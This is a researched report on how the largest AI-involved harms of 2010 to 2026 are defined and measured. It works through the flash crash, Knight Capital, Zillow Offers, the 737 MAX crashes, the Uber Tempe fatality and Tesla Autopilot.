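# The largest documented harms involving AI systems, 2010 to 2026, and what they show about future harm

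## What counts as a harm involving AI, and how is its size measured?

AI-involved harm is actual damage to people, property or rights that an automated system's output or action helped cause, or is credibly alleged to have helped cause. Such harm predates chatbots. The AI Incident Database's *About* page gives as examples a trading algorithm that caused a market "flash crash", an autonomous car that killed a pedestrian, and a facial recognition system that led to the arrest of an innocent person. The database is a public archive that editors fill from news reports, court filings and similar documents. Other organisations keep their own collections, and together the records cover enough years to ask whether the worst harm has grown since 2010.

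The running maximum is the largest harm on record up to a given date, so it can rise or stay level but never fall. If it has risen as AI systems became more capable, that is some reason to expect larger harms from the next systems. If it has stayed level through sixteen years of rapid progress, people who expect a catastrophe need to explain why. Neither inference is reliable on its own, because the maximum can also rise when more people use a technology or more time passes, and because future systems may do things that no past system could. The maximum also depends on which events a record includes and on the unit of measurement, and the people who compile the records disagree about both.

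### What the main definitions admit

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an AI incident as an "alleged harm or near harm event" in which an AI system "is implicated". The harm can be to people, property or the environment. The database records public allegations without ruling on them, so an entry shows only that somebody reported a harm. In a near harm, the system helps to create a chain of events that could readily have ended in damage if something outside the system had not intervened. An example is a robot that moves dangerously until a nearby worker cuts the power. If the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, the event usually does not qualify, because the safeguard was part of the system.

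The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, uses terms that distinguish more levels of severity. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four kinds of actual harm: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of legal duties that protect basic rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. A serious incident involves a death or serious harm to health, or a serious form of one of the other three. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts the functioning of a community or society and may exceed its ability to cope using its own resources. An AI hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to an incident.

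The OECD calls a near miss a "hazard", while the database calls it an "incident", so their incident counts are not comparable. The OECD's terms also have no numerical thresholds, so an incident is serious whether it kills one person or ten thousand. Whether an event is a disaster depends on the affected community's resources as well as on the damage, so the same loss could overwhelm a small country but not a large one. This definition is useful for emergency planning, but it can't be used to rank events by size.

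What counts as an AI system is even less settled. The AI Incident Database's editors see no clear line between algorithms and intelligence, and they accept or reject reports under a growing set of rules. Atherton and McGregor treat prediction, classification, perception, reasoning and the use of language as typical AI capabilities, but the "system" around them can include sensors, written rules, mechanical parts and human operators. They require the AI component to have helped cause the harm, so the database excludes a leak of employee data from a company's AI programme if the cause was an ordinary fault in access control. The framework in Wei and Heim's *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) is much narrower and covers only events that general-purpose AI caused.

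Military use raises a separate problem of scope. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) ran ten cases through a procedure for deciding which incidents call for an international response. One was the Israeli military's reported use of AI to identify targets. Although the database has an entry for this case, the procedure discarded it at the scope gate, a step that follows the exclusions in existing regulation. Whether to count such a case matters because it could dominate any ranking by deaths, and excluding it leaves out a use of AI whose purpose is to help select targets for attack.

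### Labels for the system and the link

Because the boundary is unsettled, it is more useful to include cases broadly and label them than to argue over whether each one belongs. This report labels each case by the kind of system involved. A rule-based system follows instructions that people wrote, without learning from data. A learned system is trained on data to do one task, such as driving a car or ranking posts in a feed. A general-purpose model is a large model usable for many tasks, like those behind ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Harm from a rule-based system is evidence about how much people hand over to machines and how badly they check them. It is weaker evidence about what happens as models become more capable, which is usually what people have in mind when they ask about the worst AI harm.

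Every case also takes a grade for the link between system and harm:

- **Direct:** the evidence establishes the system as the main cause.
- **Contributory:** the evidence establishes the system as one cause among several.
- **Alleged:** somebody claims the link and nobody has established it.

The databases count harms that an AI system contributed to on the same terms as harms it caused directly. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to apply a but-for test: would this harm probably have happened in much the same way without the system? If the answer is no, the incident qualifies, even if the system was not the sole or dominant cause. The OECD's phrase "directly or indirectly" also covers both kinds of harm.

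The but-for question often cannot be answered. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some of the uncertainty is permanent. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the system had behaved differently. Device logs may be missing or corrupt, and the developer may not know how a customer had altered the system. Mandatory reporting would reduce these gaps but not close them. The grade "alleged" therefore does not mean that a claim is weak. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to keep describing wrongdoing as alleged when a company settles a lawsuit without admitting fault, so a large and well-supported case can keep that label indefinitely.

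### Deaths, money and people affected

The OECD's *Name it to tame it* lists financial loss and the number of people affected as quantifiable aspects of harm. Deaths are easier to compare between cases than either of these, which need to be compared with more care.

Gross sums of money can overstate what society lost. The database describes a flash crash as moving billions of dollars "between parties", and in such a transfer one trader's loss is at least partly another's gain. The gross figure does indicate how violent the event was. The number of people affected doesn't measure how badly each person fared. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm, and Paeth and colleagues note that many children went into foster care. A leak of a million email addresses affects more people but does most of them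 far less harm.

A single ranking would require a way to convert between the three units, and no agreed method exists. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, built a severity scale for the database but expressly declined to claim that a given level in one category of harm equals the same level in another. Gomez and colleagues add that the choice of thresholds affects who gets attention, because property damage and casualties fit a numerical threshold easily, while diffuse or slowly accumulating harms do not. Separate lists for deaths, money and people affected avoid the need for conversion, but they may not identify a single "worst harm", and the largest harm by deaths can change while the largest by money remains the same.

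### One event or many

A single-event harm comes from one occurrence with limits in time and place, such as a crash, a breach or an afternoon's trading. A cumulative harm is the sum over many separate cases or a long period of use. The toll of a single event settles after the event ends, but a cumulative total has no natural end, and counting a longer period or a wider group of cases makes it larger. It also grows as people use a system more, even when each use becomes safer. If both kinds were ranked together, cumulative harms would eventually rank highest, and the order would largely reflect which periods and cases someone had chosen to count.

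The databases were built to record events. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, called their own definition of an incident "eventy" after material that fitted no event had piled up in the review queue. The Dutch scandal is hard to define as an event. Paeth and colleagues could not say exactly when it started, which depends on when the faulty algorithm was first used in the decisions, or when the harm to the families ended. An editor can count the scandal as one incident or count each family's case separately, and that choice changes the size of the "largest incident" by orders of magnitude.

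Gomez and colleagues also describe a harder class of case, "standing conditions", which are continuing, low-level harms across a large population, with no onset or point of resolution. Their main example is psychological harm from long use of chatbots. They also examined the non-consensual sexualised images that users made with Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. Each image might score 2 or 3 on a five-level scale, but the paper gives two readings for the whole mass that do not quite agree, even though the episode is well documented. In one passage the total reaches level 4 or 5. In another, the case scores 3 in several categories of harm but does not reach 4 in any, and there is no method for combining the scores.

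Editorial practice causes some double counting, because Atherton and McGregor allow one entry for a campaign and another for a notable event within it. A single entry can also cover many events. Paeth and colleagues mention one for a US investigation into Tesla's Autopilot that followed more than a dozen fatal accidents. An entry therefore doesn't always correspond to one event, so the harm behind it has to be classified by hand as single-event or cumulative.

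### The five-level severity scale

Most current severity ratings derive from work at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm* separates harm that has occurred from harm that may yet occur. An older scale in the AI Incident Database blurred the two. According to the database's *CSETv0* page, "critical" on that scale covers events in which many people died or almost died, so ratings of this kind cannot show how large actual harm has been.

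Mylius took CSET's categories, added quantities to them, and had a language model apply the resulting scale to every incident in the database. His ratings appeared on the AI Incident Tracker, a site of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that now covers 1,600 incidents, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*. A closely related scale then served another purpose. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 about the harm that 24 kinds of AI risk might do over five years. MIT FutureTech published the table the experts used. It has ten categories of harm, and these are its thresholds for deaths and money, with those for privacy as an example of a count of people affected:

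| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Privacy breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Up to 1,000 people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Up to 1 million people |
| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Over 1 million people, up to a society-wide collapse of privacy |
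| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

Level 4 runs from about a hundred deaths to a million, so the largest harm to date could grow a thousandfold and tracking it by level alone would show no change. The money column also has a gap, since a loss of $30 billion is too large for level 4 and too small for level 5.

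The same level can also represent very different severities in different columns, as Mylius warned and as Saeri and colleagues concede for their own table. The top of level 3 pairs 99 casualties with $100 million, or roughly $1 million each. The top of level 4 pairs a million deaths with $10 billion, or $10,000 each. Level 4 also includes both a data breach affecting a little over a million people and the loss of several hundred thousand lives. When a risk could cause several types of harm, the experts had instructions to use the highest level among them, so any mismatch between columns can affect the overall score.

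The tracker and the survey probably use identical thresholds, but this is unconfirmed. Saeri and colleagues drew their table from CSET's framework and from Mylius, and its ten categories are the same as Mylius's. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* has since added psychological harm, epistemic harm (roughly, damage to what people know and believe) and child sexual exploitation, bringing its total to 13 categories. An earlier version scored direct and indirect harm separately, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

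A 4 in the tracker may not mean the same thing as a 4 in the survey, even if every number matches. The tracker rates individual incidents and leaves out diffuse harm that builds up over many events. The survey question covered harm from a whole class of risk from 2025 to 2030, and its wording leaves open whether a million deaths would have to come in one event or could add up over the period. Comparing the tracker's past ratings with the experts' forecasts may therefore mean comparing single events with five-year totals.

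### The 737 MAX and the inclusion rule

The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner, in October 2018 and March 2019, involve all of these choices. Boeing had fitted larger engines further forward on the wings, which sometimes made the aircraft pitch up. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School, Boeing's engineers developed the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to correct this. Faulty sensor data led the software to push the nose down repeatedly. MIT Sloan's *Boeing's 737 MAX 8 Disasters* (2024) reports that the two crashes killed 346 people.

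MCAS followed rules written by engineers and learned nothing from data, but it is still one of the earliest entries in the AI Incident Database, *Incident 3*. The OECD's incident monitor also lists the crashes. Its entry, *Boeing 737 Max AI System Malfunction Leads to Fatal Crashes* (2020), classes the software as AI because it makes automated decisions from sensor data, a criterion that would also include a household thermostat. A language model wrote the entry's summary, and the OECD states that the monitor's content does not represent its official views, so the label should carry little weight as a considered judgement. The monitor has a second entry for the same crashes, *Boeing 737 Max MCAS AI System Linked to Fatal Crashes* (2020), which focuses on the investigation of Boeing's conduct, so adding up deaths across entries would count the victims twice.

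The archive's entry has the opposite fault. Its title refers to "crashes", but the description in its Japanese version, the AI Incident Database's *インシデント 3*, covers only one, in which an aircraft fell into the sea and 189 people died. The second crash killed 157. The figure of 346 combines both crashes, which involved the same fault in the same aircraft model. All three numbers fall in level 4 for physical harm on the survey's table, which again shows how little the level conveys about the size of a harm.

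The link is at least contributory, which places the case above "alleged". MCAS acted on bad data and pushed the aircraft down, but MIT Sloan also reports criticism of the US Federal Aviation Administration, whose certification process had weaknesses that a government inspector later documented. How much of the blame belongs to the software is a question for the accident investigations.

The largest AI harm by deaths depends on which systems qualify and how events are grouped. If any automated system qualifies and the two 737 MAX crashes count as one event, the maximum as of March 2019 is 346 deaths. If each crash counts separately, it is 189. If only learned systems and general-purpose models qualify, neither crash counts, and the remaining cases from those years look more like the database's example of a car that killed one pedestrian. Against that baseline, a later event with ten deaths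 would raise the maximum tenfold, while under the broader rule it would leave the maximum unchanged.

The choice of unit also reverses rankings. A ranking by money leaves out the Dutch families' loss of their children, and one by people affected may put a data leak above both crashes. Wei and Heim count only harms involving general-purpose AI. Under that rule, the early part of the record is nearly empty, and the first death with an established link to such a model is enough to become the largest harm recorded up to that point.

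## How much money have automated trading and pricing systems lost?

On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost the firm more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. The flash crash of 6 May 2010 cut the market value of shares by about $1 trillion, but most of that fall reversed within half an hour. In 2021 the property company Zillow lost hundreds of millions of dollars on homes it had bought with the help of a pricing model. The software in the two trading cases followed rules that people had written, while Zillow's model learned from data. None of these cases was a theft, unlike losses to fraud and hacking.

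### The flash crash, step by step

The main official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), written by staff of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulators for futures and shares. The commissions themselves expressed no view on the findings. The Can Turtles Fly blog post *Flash crash report released* (2010) reproduces the executive summary.

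Share prices were already falling that day because of the European debt crisis. Standing orders to buy the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies, had also dropped from nearly $6 billion early in the morning to $2.65 billion by 2:30 p.m.

At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The staff did not name the company, but Rooney notes in *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* that press reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed. The company used an algorithm that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time, and it finished the sale in 20 minutes. When the company had earlier sold a similar amount using both manual trading and algorithms that did consider price and time, the first 75,000 contracts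 took more than five hours.

Under the 9% rule, the algorithm sold more when trading volume rose, as if higher volume meant the market could absorb more sales. If 50,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, it would try to sell 4,500 in the next, even if the volume came from a few firms reselling contracts to one another.

High-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade very quickly and hold most of what they buy only briefly, probably bought many of the first contracts. They built up a combined holding of about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44. In those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts, over a third of all volume, and the selling algorithm responded to the extra volume by sending orders faster. The E-mini's price fell by about 3% in four minutes.

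The high-frequency traders then began rapidly buying and selling contracts among themselves. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7%, and standing orders to buy shrank to less than 1% of their morning level.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades could take place until an auction set a new starting price. After trading resumed, the price steadied and then rose. The algorithm kept selling until about 2:51, while prices were climbing, so the market's direction depended on the number of willing buyers as well as the algorithm's orders.

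Individual shares had a separate crisis that began at about the same time. Many firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell had their systems pause automatically after sharp price moves. Some of these firms came back with smaller offers, and a significant number withdrew completely. Orders to sell at whatever price was available then met only stub quotes, which are placeholder prices that firms post far from the real price to satisfy a duty to quote. Some shares traded at a penny and others at $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by about 3:00 p.m. The exchanges and the brokerage industry's own regulator later cancelled every trade made at a price 60% or more away from the security's 2:40 p.m. price. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities.

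### What the crash cost

Rooney reports that the Dow Jones index fell by nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in market value. Market value is the latest price multiplied by the number of shares, so a few trades at a lower price reduce the value of every share, including those nobody sold. The main indices were already down by more than 4% when the sudden fall began. They dropped a further 5% to 6% before recovering to close about 3% below the previous day. An investor who held a broad fund throughout the afternoon therefore ended the day slightly better off than just before the crash.

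The lasting losses fell on people who sold at the low prices and whose trades were not cancelled. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., about 2 billion shares changed hands for more than $56 billion, and over 98% of them traded within 10% of their 2:40 price. If all of those shares had sold for 10% too little, the sellers would have lost about $6 billion to the buyers. The actual transfer was almost certainly much smaller. This estimate leaves out futures and share trades outside the 10% range, which involved fewer than 40 million shares before the cancellations. Some sellers in those trades lost heavily, because the exchanges let trades stand even at prices 59% too low.

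The $1 trillion therefore doesn't belong in the same column as money that a firm or a household permanently lost.

### The dispute over the cause

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, examined every regular E-mini trade during the main trading hours of 6 May and the three days before it, covering more than 15,000 accounts. Among the accounts that bought and sold all day while holding few contracts, it labelled the 16 most active as high-frequency traders. Together, these 16 never held more than about 4,000 contracts. All the intermediaries together, including slower ones, never held more than 6,000, so a sale of 75,000 was far more than they were willing to absorb.

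The researchers also measured, second by second, how each group's holdings moved with prices. High-frequency traders showed the same pattern during the crash as on the previous three days, while the pattern for the slower market makers changed. On ordinary days, prices tended to rise in the second after high-frequency traders bought. This suggests they were trading ahead of price changes, whereas a traditional market maker buys as prices fall.

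Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) went further in an earlier version of the paper, revised in 2014, concluding that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by taking the last contracts available at the best price before slower traders could reach them. The two versions are compatible, because a strategy that does little damage in a calm market can deepen a fall when buyers are scarce. The researchers could not measure how much this behaviour cost other traders because the CFTC had closed academic access to the data.

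The CME objected to the focus on the mutual fund. In a reply that Misunderstood Finance (2010) reposted, it said the 75,000 contracts were a legitimate hedge and made up 1.3% of the day's E-mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran. The 6,000 contracts that intermediaries were prepared to hold are a better measure of the order's size, because volume that afternoon included thousands of contracts that the same firms bought and resold within seconds.

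Sources also disagreed about how the fund sold. Nanex, a market data company, argued that the fund's orders always waited for a buyer and never traded immediately at the price on offer. But Kirilenko and colleagues cite a study by Menkveld and Yueshen that found half of the fund's sell orders were market orders, which do trade immediately.

Five years after the crash, British police arrested Navinder Singh Sarao, who traded E-minis from his parents' house in London. He had used an automated program, among other methods, for "spoofing", which means placing large orders and cancelling them before they can trade, to mislead others about supply and demand. Fortune (2016) reported that he pleaded guilty to federal charges that he had contributed to the crash. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's case summary, *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*, he admitted to spoofing from at least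 January 2009 to at least April 2014 and to making at least $12.8 million from it. The summary does not mention the flash crash. In January 2020 a judge sentenced him to a year of home detention after prosecutors praised his cooperation and asked her to spare him further jail time (Los Angeles Times, *Trader blamed for 2010 ‘flash crash’ gets no jail for spoofing*, 2020).

Sarao's guilty plea is stronger evidence of fraud than of a part in the crash. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin studied detailed market data in *The Flash Crash* (2016) and, according to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*, thought it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused the crash. They blamed market conditions combined with a large sell order executed disruptively, which supports the regulators' staff's account. Sarao also spoofed for about five years, so spoofing alone was clearly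 not enough to cause a crash of this kind.

The selling algorithm contributed to the crash, as did market conditions, the fund's choice of settings and the reactions of other firms' software. The staff's account and the paper by Kirilenko and colleagues do not independently confirm each other, because the staff based their account partly on an early draft of the paper.

### Knight Capital

Knight's loss has a simpler cause. The SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013) traces it to changes in the firm's software over nine years. Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its systems, SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller "child" orders and sent them to exchanges and other trading venues.

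SMARS still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each customer and stopped sending child orders when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software without retesting Power Peg, which would now keep sending child orders after the customer's order was complete.

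In July 2012 Knight prepared for a new New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. Its programmers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers but missed the last one. Nobody noticed the mistake, and Knight had no written rule requiring a second person to check the work.

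When the market opened on 1 August, orders with the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. SMARS sent millions of child orders to fill 212 customer orders, which produced 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the customers' orders were complete, but it could not pass this information to SMARS.

Several things could have limited the damage:

- Knight's computers had sent staff 97 e-mails before the market opened, with an error that read "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
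- The unwanted trades accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but no automatic control blocked orders when the account exceeded it. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares that it had not meant to buy and had sold short another $3.15 billion, together more than 3,000 times the limit.
- The main risk monitor depended on people watching it. It did not display the limits or raise alarms, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.
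- Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system. Technicians looked for the fault while SMARS kept trading, and at one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. This activated Power Peg on those servers too.

The loss came to roughly $10 million a minute. Other traders gained some of this money. The SEC found that Knight's orders gave some participants better prices than they would otherwise have had and gave others worse ones. Knight's loss was permanent. The firm settled without admitting or denying the findings, but the account of events is detailed enough to grade the link between SMARS and the loss as direct, because SMARS placed orders that nobody wanted and those orders produced the loss. Human decisions explain why the fault existed and why it lasted 45 minutes.

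Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to generate prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not consider whether its others could send erroneous orders. Ten months later it lost about 60 times as much, so the first loss would have been a poor guide to the size of the next.

### Zillow Offers

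Zillow, a US property website, began buying homes directly from owners in 2018 through Zillow Offers, which renovated and resold them. Its offers relied on a machine-learning model that estimated what each home would sell for. In November 2021 Zillow announced that it would close the business. It reduced the book value of its homes by about $304 million for the third quarter and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the fourth. The total is around $550 million, which is more than Knight lost.

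Rich Barton, then Zillow's chief executive, said that house prices had proved far less predictable than the company had expected. By this account the model was mainly at fault, but managers decided how much to stake on its forecasts. An error of a few per cent that would cost little across a hundred homes costs a great deal across thousands. Press reports also described managers raising offers above the model's figures to buy more homes. If those reports are right, some of the overpayment was deliberate. The model is therefore best graded as a contributory cause of the loss, and the public evidence isn't enough to reliably separate the effect of its errors from that of the managers' choices.

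Whether Zillow's loss counts as a system failure also depends on the definition. Knight's software did something nobody at the firm intended, whereas Zillow's model worked as intended but got some forecasts wrong, as any forecaster will. If wrong forecasts count as failures, the list should also include losses from bad years at investment funds that trade on learned models, and some of those may well be larger than Zillow's. If only malfunctions count, Knight's loss would stay on the list but Zillow's would not.

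In a post for the LSE business blog, Kirilenko and his co-authors cite the "flash rally" in US government bonds on 15 October 2014 as evidence that the flash crash was not an isolated event. They give no estimate of losses from the rally, and a brief swing in bond prices raises the same problem as the $1 trillion figure.

### Circuit breakers and market-access rules

In June 2010 the SEC approved circuit breakers for individual shares. According to Rooney, they stop trading in a share across all US markets for five minutes if its price moves by 10% within five minutes. The E-mini's recovery after a five-second pause is some evidence that such halts work, although a single recovery cannot show what would have happened without the pause. Kirilenko and colleagues recommend greater use of such halts in the 2014 version of their paper.

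Some pauses also did harm that afternoon. When individual firms' systems paused, buyers disappeared while orders to sell kept arriving, and some shares fell to a penny. The CME's pause stopped buyers and sellers together and reopened the market with an auction, which gave new buyers time to respond. This coordination is probably why the CME's pause worked better, and market-wide circuit breakers also provide it.

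Circuit breakers limit sudden price moves, but they don't limit how much one firm can lose. Knight's trades helped move 37 stocks by more than 10%, but a price can move that far over 45 minutes without moving 10% in any five-minute period. A firm can also lose heavily by trading enormous quantities at fairly normal prices.

The SEC's market-access rule addresses errors by individual firms. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, and its last requirements took effect a year later. It requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits. A broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply.

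Knight's loss came eight months after the rule was fully in force. Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they were adequate, but it had mostly listed the existing controls and checked that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) fined Knight $12 million in its first case under the rule and required it to hire an independent consultant. The fine was less than 3% of Knight's loss, so the loss itself was probably a stronger warning to other brokers.

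The number of failures the rule has prevented since then is hard to measure, because a blocked order causes no public loss. Knight's case shows that the rule worked only if each broker connected its limits to software that could stop an order. Neither the rule nor the circuit breakers would have helped Zillow, which bought homes outside the securities markets, over months, with its managers' approval.

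## How many people have died in failures of automated vehicles and aircraft controls?

The two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX airliner killed 346 people. Deaths involving automated driving have mostly occurred one at a time. The US road-safety regulator linked 14 deaths to drivers' misuse of Tesla's Autopilot in crashes reported up to August 2023. By October 2026, three people had died in crashes involving Waymo's driverless taxis, though the taxis were apparently not at fault. Each of these road counts covers only one company.

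### The two 737 MAX crashes

MCAS, the rule-based control software on the 737 MAX, lowered the nose when the angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air) became too large. It did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. MCAS took the angle from a single sensor, and if the reading was falsely high, it pushed the nose down unnecessarily. The pilots could raise the nose, but MCAS lowered it again because the false reading remained.

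Lion Air Flight 610 crashed on 29 October 2018 while flying from Jakarta to Pangkal Pinang, killing all 189 people on board. The aircraft was two months old, and its problems had begun three days earlier, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. Indonesia's investigators found that neither the flight manual nor the crew's training included any information about MCAS.

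Bellamy (2019) notes that the investigators' final report contains 89 findings and does not single out one cause. The report describes a combination of a misaligned sensor, gaps in pilots' reporting and training, flaws in the design of MCAS, and poor oversight of its certification. The investigators also listed nine contributing factors, including the reliance on a single sensor. By their definition, quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), a contributing factor is anything whose absence would have made the accident less likely or less severe, so the list doesn't show which factor mattered most.

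Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157 people. By then, regulators around the world, including Ethiopia's, had ordered airlines to give pilots Boeing's instructions for dealing with unexpected stabiliser movement, but had not required formal training, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

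Official investigators disagreed about this second crash. Ethiopian investigators named the repeated nose-down commands from MCAS as the probable cause, according to AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. Africanews (2022) reported that the head of the investigation blamed Boeing for not disclosing the problems with MCAS early enough. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) objected that Boeing had given all 737 MAX operators information about MCAS four months before the crash. It also concluded that an impact, most likely with a bird, had broken off the sensor's vane, and that the crew could have recovered the aircraft by following existing procedures. France's accident investigators, the BEA (2023), agreed with the Ethiopian conclusions about MCAS but wanted a fuller analysis of the crew's performance.

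All three agencies accept that MCAS pushed the nose down because of a bad sensor reading, but they differ on how much the crew's response mattered. MCAS contributed to the Lion Air crash. Ethiopian investigators concluded that it directly caused the Ethiopian crash, while the NTSB concluded that it contributed. The NTSB's argument does little to clear the design, because if a single broken sensor forces pilots to respond quickly and correctly to a system they have never trained on, some crew will eventually fail to do so.

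After the second crash, authorities grounded the 737 MAX worldwide for 20 months, according to Flightradar24. In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion to resolve a US criminal charge that it had deceived the aviation regulator about MCAS. A judge dismissed the case in November 2025 at the government's request.

### Driver assistance and driverless operation

A driver-assistance system can steer, accelerate and brake, but a person must watch the road and take over when necessary. Engineers call this Level 2 automation, and Tesla classifies Autopilot as Level 2. In driverless operation, nobody in the car has that duty. Waymo's taxis usually operate this way, carrying only passengers or driving empty. Companies also test driverless technology with an employee behind the wheel as a backup.

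The distinction between driver assistance and driverless cars affects how strongly a crash can be attributed to the system. A crash under driver assistance nearly always involves a person who should have intervened, so the system is rarely the only cause. Since a driverless car has no such person, the question is whether the car or another road user caused the crash.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

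On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car, a modified Volvo, killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself with a backup operator in the driver's seat. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from the car's data.

The woman was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crosswalk. The car was travelling at about 44 mph when it first detected her, 5.6 seconds before impact, and classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds, the software repeatedly changed her classification between vehicle, bicycle and "other". Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing. It predicted that she would either stay where she was or move along the neighbouring lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because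 Uber's design did not allow for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would cause violent stops. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if braking could still prevent the collision entirely. By then it could not, so the car sounded an alarm and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator had been looking down towards her phone and took the wheel 0.02 seconds before impact. The car hit the woman at 39 mph.

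Uber's car was 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before impact, and at the braking rate Tempe police calculated for that road, it could have stopped in about 75 feet. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, and it named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against complacency contributed, as did the pedestrian's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight. Uber had also turned off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking.

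The AI system was therefore a contributing cause of the death. The changing classifications were a failure of perception, but Uber's engineers chose to delay and limit the braking. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history and to brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

### Tesla's Autopilot

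Autopilot combines cruise control that adjusts to traffic with steering that keeps the car in its lane. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA closed the investigation in April 2024 with its report *Autopilot System Driver Controls*.

NHTSA set aside 489 crashes, mostly because there was too little evidence, another driver was at fault or Autopilot was not fully engaged. The other 467 fell into three groups. In 211 the Tesla hit something in its path, in 145 it lost grip on a wet or slippery road, and in 111 it left the road after the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering. The 13 fatal crashes that NHTSA linked to misuse of Autopilot, which killed 14 people, were all in the first group.

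The 14 deaths are a cautious count. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that 29 of the 956 crashes were fatal. The final count excludes 16 of these. Four had too little evidence to judge, one involved a test version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system, seven were unrelated to Autopilot or happened without it fully engaged, and in four the other vehicle was at fault.

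Drivers often had plenty of time to react. An attentive driver would have seen the hazard at least five seconds before impact in 59 of the 109 collisions with enough data to measure this, and at least ten seconds before in 19. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot's capabilities encouraged drivers to rely on it while its checks on their attention were weak, and that the name "Autopilot" also encouraged drivers to trust it too much. Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles in December 2023 to improve the warnings. When NHTSA closed its investigation, it opened another into whether the remedy worked.

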